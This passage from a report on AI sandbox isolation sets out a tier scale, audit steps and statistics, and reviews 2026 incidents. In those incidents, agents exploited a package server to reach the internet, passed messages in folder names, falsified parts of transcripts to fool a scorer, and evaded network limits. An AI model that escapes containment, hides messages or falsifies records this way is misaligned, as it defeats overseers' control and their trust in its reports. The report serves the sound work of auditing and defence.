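Grade C includes the operator's tests because an outsider's visit in March cannot detect a firewall rule that someone changes in April. For tier 4, people inspect the cables and rooms at intervals, and the test before each run covers only what could have changed since the last inspection.

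A failed test shows that the claimed tier was wrong, so the system moves to whatever tier it passes. The failure doesn't lower the assurance grade.

The two ratings don't combine into a single score. A 1C sandbox can contact more systems than a 3A sandbox is supposed to, but readers know much more about the 1C sandbox. For a harmless coding test, 1C is probably the better choice. For a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, neither is good enough, and the operator should run the missing tests on the tier 3 network.

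### Choosing a tier the task can survive

The highest tier isn't always best, because a task can become impossible without the connections it needs. For example, OpenAI unintentionally made a spreadsheet task impossible this way in May 2026. Copying the online files the task needed into the sandbox would have let OpenAI keep the network closed and removed the agent's reason for trying to open it.

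The operator should list what a task needs before choosing a tier. Files and software libraries can usually go into the sandbox in advance, which allows tier 3. If a task needs fresh content from a few known sites, tier 2 is a reasonable choice, though some programs will still fail. On Hawk, for example, a Java program may ignore the proxy settings and fail to connect, and a web browser may reject the proxy's security certificate.

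Hacking tests are the hardest case. Irregular says models need internet access for a full test of their cybersecurity abilities (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). This claim has some merit because real attackers look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A score from a closed network may underestimate what a model could do with internet access.

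But much of that work doesn't need the open internet. An operator can load the tools and documentation in advance and build fictional websites with planted passwords for the model to find. The open internet is needed only to test whether the model can exploit it in ways the test's designers didn't think of, which is also the most dangerous thing to test on live systems. Each Tier 0 test should require a specific justification and people who watch the run and can stop it.

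### Five environments on the scale

| Environment | Reach tier | Assurance grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment before July 2026, with the package server | 2 as described, 0 in use | A |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | 3 as described, 0 as found | A |
| Anthropic's default for outside evaluators | 1 as written, 2 with a suitable proxy | B if the evaluator records the checks |
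| Hawk at strict, with no hosts named | 3 if the provider's tools are off | A until the user tests it |
| The draft SL5 network | 4 on one site, 3 across several | A |

The grades for the first two environments apply to the claims as described. Investigators settled whether those claims were true when they found the open connections.

OpenAI's first post described network access as limited to installing packages through "a proxy and cache for package registries", which is almost exactly the definition of tier 2. In practice, nothing effectively limited the package server to package sites, so the sandbox's least restricted route led to the open internet. The tier 2 test, in which a tester tries to contact an unrelated website from the package server itself, could have exposed this before anyone knew of a flaw in the server's software.

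Some of OpenAI's workloads could also use the web cache, which let agents create repositories on Hugging Face in May. A cache that passes on such requests doesn't meet tier 2, so those workloads were at tier 1 at best, and at tier 0 if the cache could contact any site that OpenAI hadn't explicitly forbidden.

OpenAI says it tested the sandbox, but it has not published a record of checks before each run, so the environment gets an A. Even a good test in June would have expired on 6 July, when OpenAI brought the rebuilt package server online.

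Irregular's tests had the largest gap between described and actual isolation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which implies tier 3. According to CyberScoop, the prompt also gave the model the target's name and "internal addresses within our network" for the simulated target, which fits a closed exercise. But some of the models' containers could open real websites, so those runs are at tier 0. Runs in which the target machine had the open connection are also at tier 0, because the model was supposed to take over that machine.

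Anthropic's rules for evaluators are harder to place because the tier depends on the evaluator's setup. The rules permit one named destination, the model's API, which is tier 1. They don't require limits on which API functions the sandbox can use, although the flaw in Cowork showed why such limits matter. If the evaluator adds a proxy that passes only messages to the model under test, the sandbox reaches tier 2. If the evaluator runs the test software outside the sandbox, as Hawk does, the sandbox needs no API connection and can reach tier 3.

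The rules also call for a check before every evaluation, which is most of what grade B requires, but they don't mention keeping the results. An evaluation can also consist of thousands of runs, and grade B requires a test before each one, so a single check at the start would not be enough.

Hawk set to strict with no hosts named is the clearest example of tier 3. The sandbox can't reach the internet or other tests, and the task can't change that. On installations where the sandbox keeps a network card, it may still reach the cluster's name-lookup server, so a tester should confirm that the server doesn't pass lookups to the outside. Hawk won't start a strict run if it can't apply one of the level's controls. This protects well against a missing setting, but METR writes that Hawk does not yet test the sandbox for ways out or check the configuration automatically before a hacking test. The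 user has to run these checks to get from 3A to 3B.

The draft SL5 network belongs at tier 4 if it occupies one site and people carry approved data in on drives. If it spans several cities, it fails the tier 4 test because the encrypted cables between them are a physical path outside. Tier 3 is then the nearest fit, but it somewhat underrates the design, since several dedicated encryption devices in a row should be much harder to defeat than an ordinary firewall rule. Its grade is A because the network exists only as a design and can't yet be tested.

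### Where the scale can mislead

The SL5 example points to the scale's main weakness, which is that one tier can cover networks with very different enforcement. A standard Hawk sandbox with no network settings and a strict sandbox on Nitro can both be at tier 3. The Hawk sandbox may be an ordinary container, which shares a kernel with its host and relies on the cluster's network rules. If the model's code took over that kernel, it could probably interfere with network rules enforced on the host. The Nitro sandbox may have its own kernel and no network card.

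Graphics chips create the same problem within Hawk's strict level. None of Hawk's stronger barriers can give a sandbox access to a graphics chip, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, with the launcher's express permission. The network rules and the tier stay the same. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends compensating with measures such as closer monitoring or dedicated machines.

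A developer can deal with much of this by adding a few words to the rating. "3B, no network card, separate kernel" is still short, and a reader can tell it apart from "3B, firewall rule on a shared host".

The tiers rank risk imperfectly. A tier 1 sandbox whose only destination is a server the developer owns may be safer than a tier 2 sandbox that can fetch pages from two hundred public sites. The scale doesn't record how many destinations a sandbox can reach or who owns them, though both affect risk. It is more useful for ruling out isolation claims that are too weak for the work than for choosing between two networks one tier apart.

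Exceptions are also difficult to summarise. METR's documentation includes a sample configuration that sets a group of tasks to strict and then gives one of them full internet access. Calling the group "strict" would be correct by Hawk's definition, even though one task would be at tier 0.

The problem gets worse when a developer rates a whole testing programme. Suppose it has 200 tests, with 180 at tier 3, 15 at tier 2 and five at tier 0. The average is 2.85, which looks excellent even though five tests had open internet access. If the developer instead rates the programme by its least restricted test, the rating is 0, and readers can't tell that the other 195 tests were more isolated. The developer should publish the number of tests at each tier and name those at tier 0, particularly if they are hacking tests. It should count even a ten-minute exception, unless staff had closed the connection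 and repeated the pass test before the model started.

A tier describes the connections that the rules permit and a tester can observe, so it doesn't measure the risk of an undiscovered software flaw. At tier 3, the most worrying case is the sandbox's link to the test software. On Hawk, the runner reads whatever the sandbox sends back, and it has open internet access so that it can call models and install packages. Hawk uses Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and UK AISI warned in August 2025 that agents might in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. If such an attack worked against a Hawk runner, the agent could get online even if every network rule on the sandbox was correct. Limiting the runner's outbound connections to the model service and a few package sources would reduce the damage but would be somewhat less convenient.

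A high tier also doesn't prevent a model from learning a lot about the people testing it. UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox that blocked all outside access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to explore. The agent identified UK AISI by name, partly from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It also worked out the operator's full name, part of the cloud set-up and a timeline of the organisation's research. Closing more connections won't hide details that are already in the sandbox, so an operator who wants to keep them from a model has to remove them.

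## How to audit an isolation claim

An auditor tests an isolation claim much as engineers test connections on their own network, but the auditor has no stake in the result and keeps enough evidence for someone else to check the result. That is the main difference between grades B and C on the scale above.

OpenAI's August commitment is a good example because it is fairly specific. Under it, high-risk or untrusted workloads get no direct or transitive internet access, apart from a cached internet service that some tasks need.

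### The audit in order

The auditor first establishes the claim's scope by copying the claim word for word, noting the version of the document, and getting a list of every environment the claim covers. OpenAI doesn't define "untrusted", so the auditor needs a written definition before testing anything. The auditor should also compare the list of environments with a record that the network team doesn't keep, such as the cloud provider's bills. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because its list of runs with possible internet access was incomplete. If there are too many environments to test, the auditor should choose the sample.

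Next, the auditor exports the rules in force from the running machines, because the file an engineer wrote may not match what the system does. On Hawk, for example, some strict sandboxes that would normally run on Amazon's small virtual machines run on gVisor instead, perhaps because they need an extra storage volume. METR notes that the runner logs the reason. The substitution isn't a fault, but an auditor who read only the launch file could describe the wrong kind of barrier.

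The auditor then runs the connection test described earlier, sending harmless requests to their own server from every machine and login the model could use. Each request carries a unique label that shows where it came from. Some requests should use the server's name and others its numeric address, on several ports (the numbered channels that separate kinds of traffic), because network rules often treat these differently. The auditor should also run the name-lookup service for the test address, so that a lookup leaves a record even if the request fails. Leaving the server on for a day afterwards may catch data that a shared service forwards in batches.

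A network like OpenAI's before July could pass every one of those tests, because its package server relayed agents' requests to outside sites only after the agents exploited a flaw in it. The auditor therefore needs an administrator's login on each shared service, to send the same requests from there. This assumes that someone has already broken into the service, which is realistic because, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level control of its package server from 26 June until the server failed on 4 July. For the August commitment, the most important service to test is the cache that high-risk workloads use.

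Shared services can also connect sandboxes to each other. To test for this, the auditor writes a harmless marker to a shared service from one sandbox and looks for it from another, using only the permissions a model would have. The search must cover names as well as file contents, because in July the agents wrote messages in folder names. If the model has web tools that run on its provider's computers, the auditor should also ask the model to open the test address with them.

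The auditor must also confirm that a workload can't change its own limits. The auditor tries to alter the firewall rules, proxy settings and allowlist, first with full control of the sandbox and then with full control of any virtual machine around it, and repeats the connection tests. The result depends on whether a request arrives, not on whether a setting looks editable. METR warns that some controls inside gVisor look open but are imitations, and changing them has no effect on the host. The auditor should also compare the accounts and add-ons on each shared service with an approved list. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised account, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings on the package server.

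The auditor checks the logs after running the tests because the tests show whether the logs work. If the auditor's blocked requests don't appear in the network log, an absence of suspicious traffic on other days proves little. The log should be stored where the model can't reach it. Transcripts are weaker evidence, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the OpenAI incident, making it look as if they had run different commands. The changes were small and the agents were trying to fool a scorer, but an auditor would have read the same false record.

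Finally, the auditor repeats the tests after changes. The audit report can include a fingerprint of the exported rules, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The audit's result then applies only while the fingerprint matches. Between visits, the operator has to keep running its own automatic tests.

| Stage | Evidence to keep | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact claim, its date, the full list of environments and how the auditor chose among them | An environment that fits the claim is missing from the list |
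| Rules in force | The exported rules and their fingerprint | A rule permits a connection that the claim excludes |
| Connections from inside | Records from both ends, and a successful request from a machine known to be online | Any request or lookup arrives that the stated exceptions don't cover |
| Shared services | The same records for each service | A service contacts a site it shouldn't, or one sandbox finds another's mark |
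| Control of limits | Settings before and after each attempt | A change from inside lets a request through |
| Logs | Entries for the tests and for the period since the last audit | An outbound connection that nobody can explain |
| Repeats | Dated list of changes and tests | A run started after a change but before a new test |

A claim of "no internet access" is false if even one request gets through, however many others the network blocked. If the request from the online machine doesn't arrive, or the log lacks the test attempts, the auditor's verdict should be "inconclusive" rather than pass or fail, and the developer shouldn't report it as a pass.

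### Why a sample of transcripts would have missed the problem

Reading transcripts seems like an obvious alternative, but intrusions are too rare for a small sample to catch. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 runs in its first review. If an auditor had read 1,000 of those transcripts at random, the chance of missing all six would have been:

(1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)^6 ≈ 0.958

That leaves about a 4% chance of including even one. For a 95% chance, the auditor must read a fraction f of the transcripts such that (1 − f)^6 = 0.05. This gives f ≈ 0.393, or about 55,400 transcripts.

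Even that sample would probably have missed at least one incident, because four of the six runs belonged to just one of the three incidents.

| Transcripts read | Chance of including at least one intrusion | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that whoever reads a run recognises every intrusion in it, which is optimistic because the runs last many hours and consist largely of legitimate attacks. No sample of these runs, however large, could have included the January incident.

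One connection test per environment would have found the routes behind Anthropic's incidents, provided that it covered every machine and login from which a connection could start. For an evaluator with 200 environments and six machines or logins to test in each, that would be 1,200 requests, which software could send in minutes.

### What zero failures proves

If a fraction p of all cases would fail a test, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

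p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if all 300 tests pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero.

If 1,000 transcripts are clean, the upper bound on the intrusion rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 141,006 runs would include about 420 intrusions, seventy times the number Anthropic found. An auditor would need about 30,000 clean transcripts to support a claim that intrusions happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the rate Irregular gave for its advanced simulations.

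The same limit applies if an auditor samples environments. If an auditor tests 60 environments chosen at random from a thousand and finds them all closed, around 5% of the thousand, or about 50, could still be open. Since each test takes little effort, it makes more sense to test all of them.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred requests from one sandbox in one afternoon all meet the same firewall rule, so they amount to little more than one test. The formula applies to a testing programme only if n is the number of environments the auditor drew at random from that programme.

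Escape attempts are harder to interpret than connection tests. If a model tries 300 times to escape a sandbox and always fails, the upper bound on its success rate is 1% per attempt, which would still allow 100 escapes in 10,000 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes. At that rate, 300 attempts would have only a 3% chance of producing even one success. The bound also applies only to the model tested, and the next model may be better at escaping.

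### What METR's reviews covered

METR has done the most prominent outside reviews of the 2026 incidents, but its published work is not an audit of network isolation. For the OpenAI incident, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

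The visit was originally going to last two days, but OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice, partly because they had pointed out that their data was incomplete. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR was free to describe the scope and terms.

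Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began at the announcement, they ended in early November, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

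METR's access to Anthropic has since grown. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

An older arrangement was much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can't tell whether a firewall rule it describes is in force.

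An isolation audit needs different access from these reviews. The auditor must be able to export network rules, run harmless commands inside sandboxes and on shared services, and read logs that the test environment can't alter. Employee-like access might include the rules and logs, but few employees have an administrator's login on every shared service, so the contract should explicitly grant the auditor those logins.

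Security firms are probably the best equipped for this work, since they routinely test networks. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI after the July incident, and Anthropic now uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has itself been affected by an isolation failure. A government body such as UK AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it had its own incident in July despite its expertise in sandboxes. METR, which also runs its own tests, reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its test agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

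### What laws and agreements require

No law or agreement discussed here requires an outside audit of network isolation.

| Text | Outside assessment | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and their safeguards | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so | Not mentioned; models with systemic risk need adequate cybersecurity |
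| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use independent evaluators for models, with exceptions | Sandboxes, as a way to stop a model copying itself out |
| White House Accord | Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor | Not mentioned in the published deadlines, though one phrase comes close |

California's law lets a developer comply by describing a modest use of third parties. But a developer that promised a yearly connection test by an outsider in its safety framework would have to keep that promise. The EU's power to appoint experts is stronger because it doesn't require the developer's invitation. However, it covers evaluations of the model, so the experts could study what a model can do without learning which sites its test sandbox can contact.

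The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September, is the most immediate source of new audits. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

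*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, contains the phrase closest to isolation: the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes the right outcome, but a company could try to achieve it entirely by training and monitoring its models, without closing any connection. "Unexpected" also depends on what the company expected, so a model's use of the internet might not count if staff knew that its sandbox was online.

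Companies could use the January standards to make more precise commitments, such as "No high-risk test starts until requests from every machine in it have failed to reach an outside server." An auditor could check that for a single environment in an afternoon.

### Independence, confidentiality and routine

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is scientifically premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, writes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. This is a serious problem for an audit of whether a model might seize control, because nobody knows how to measure that. It is much less serious for networks, because engineers already know how to find out whether a request reached a server. They mostly lack a clear claim to test.

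Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it gets model access and credits from the companies it assesses. In its report on OpenAI, METR also acknowledged that its reviewers knew their work might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

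An isolation test leaves less room for that kind of judgement, since a request either arrives or doesn't. A developer could influence the result more easily by choosing which environments the auditor sees. A paid auditor who picks the environments may therefore produce better evidence than an unpaid one who tests only those the developer offers.

Confidentiality can make an audit hard for outsiders to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful warning, though it covers a different subject. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

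That reason hardly applies to a sentence such as "We tested 40 environments on 3 December, and no request got out." The contract should guarantee that the auditor can publish the scope, date, result and number of exceptions. It should also set a deadline for publishing a failure, even if the developer hasn't closed the route by then.

The auditor's notes are more sensitive, and attackers target auditors too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive. An auditor can reduce the risk by leaving the full evidence on the developer's premises and taking away only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change to the evidence.

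Audits also become less reliable if they are repeated unchanged. If the auditor always uses the same test server, a network that blocks only that server's address will pass every audit. This can happen by accident, since an engineer might notice requests to an unfamiliar server and block it as a precaution. The auditor should therefore change the address each time and at least occasionally arrive without notice.

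Testing the people and software that do the routine checks also helps. With the developer's permission, the auditor can open a harmless connection in a copy of an environment and see whether the next check finds it. Detecting all of ten planted faults would be encouraging, but by the same formula the checks could still be missing up to 26% of such faults.
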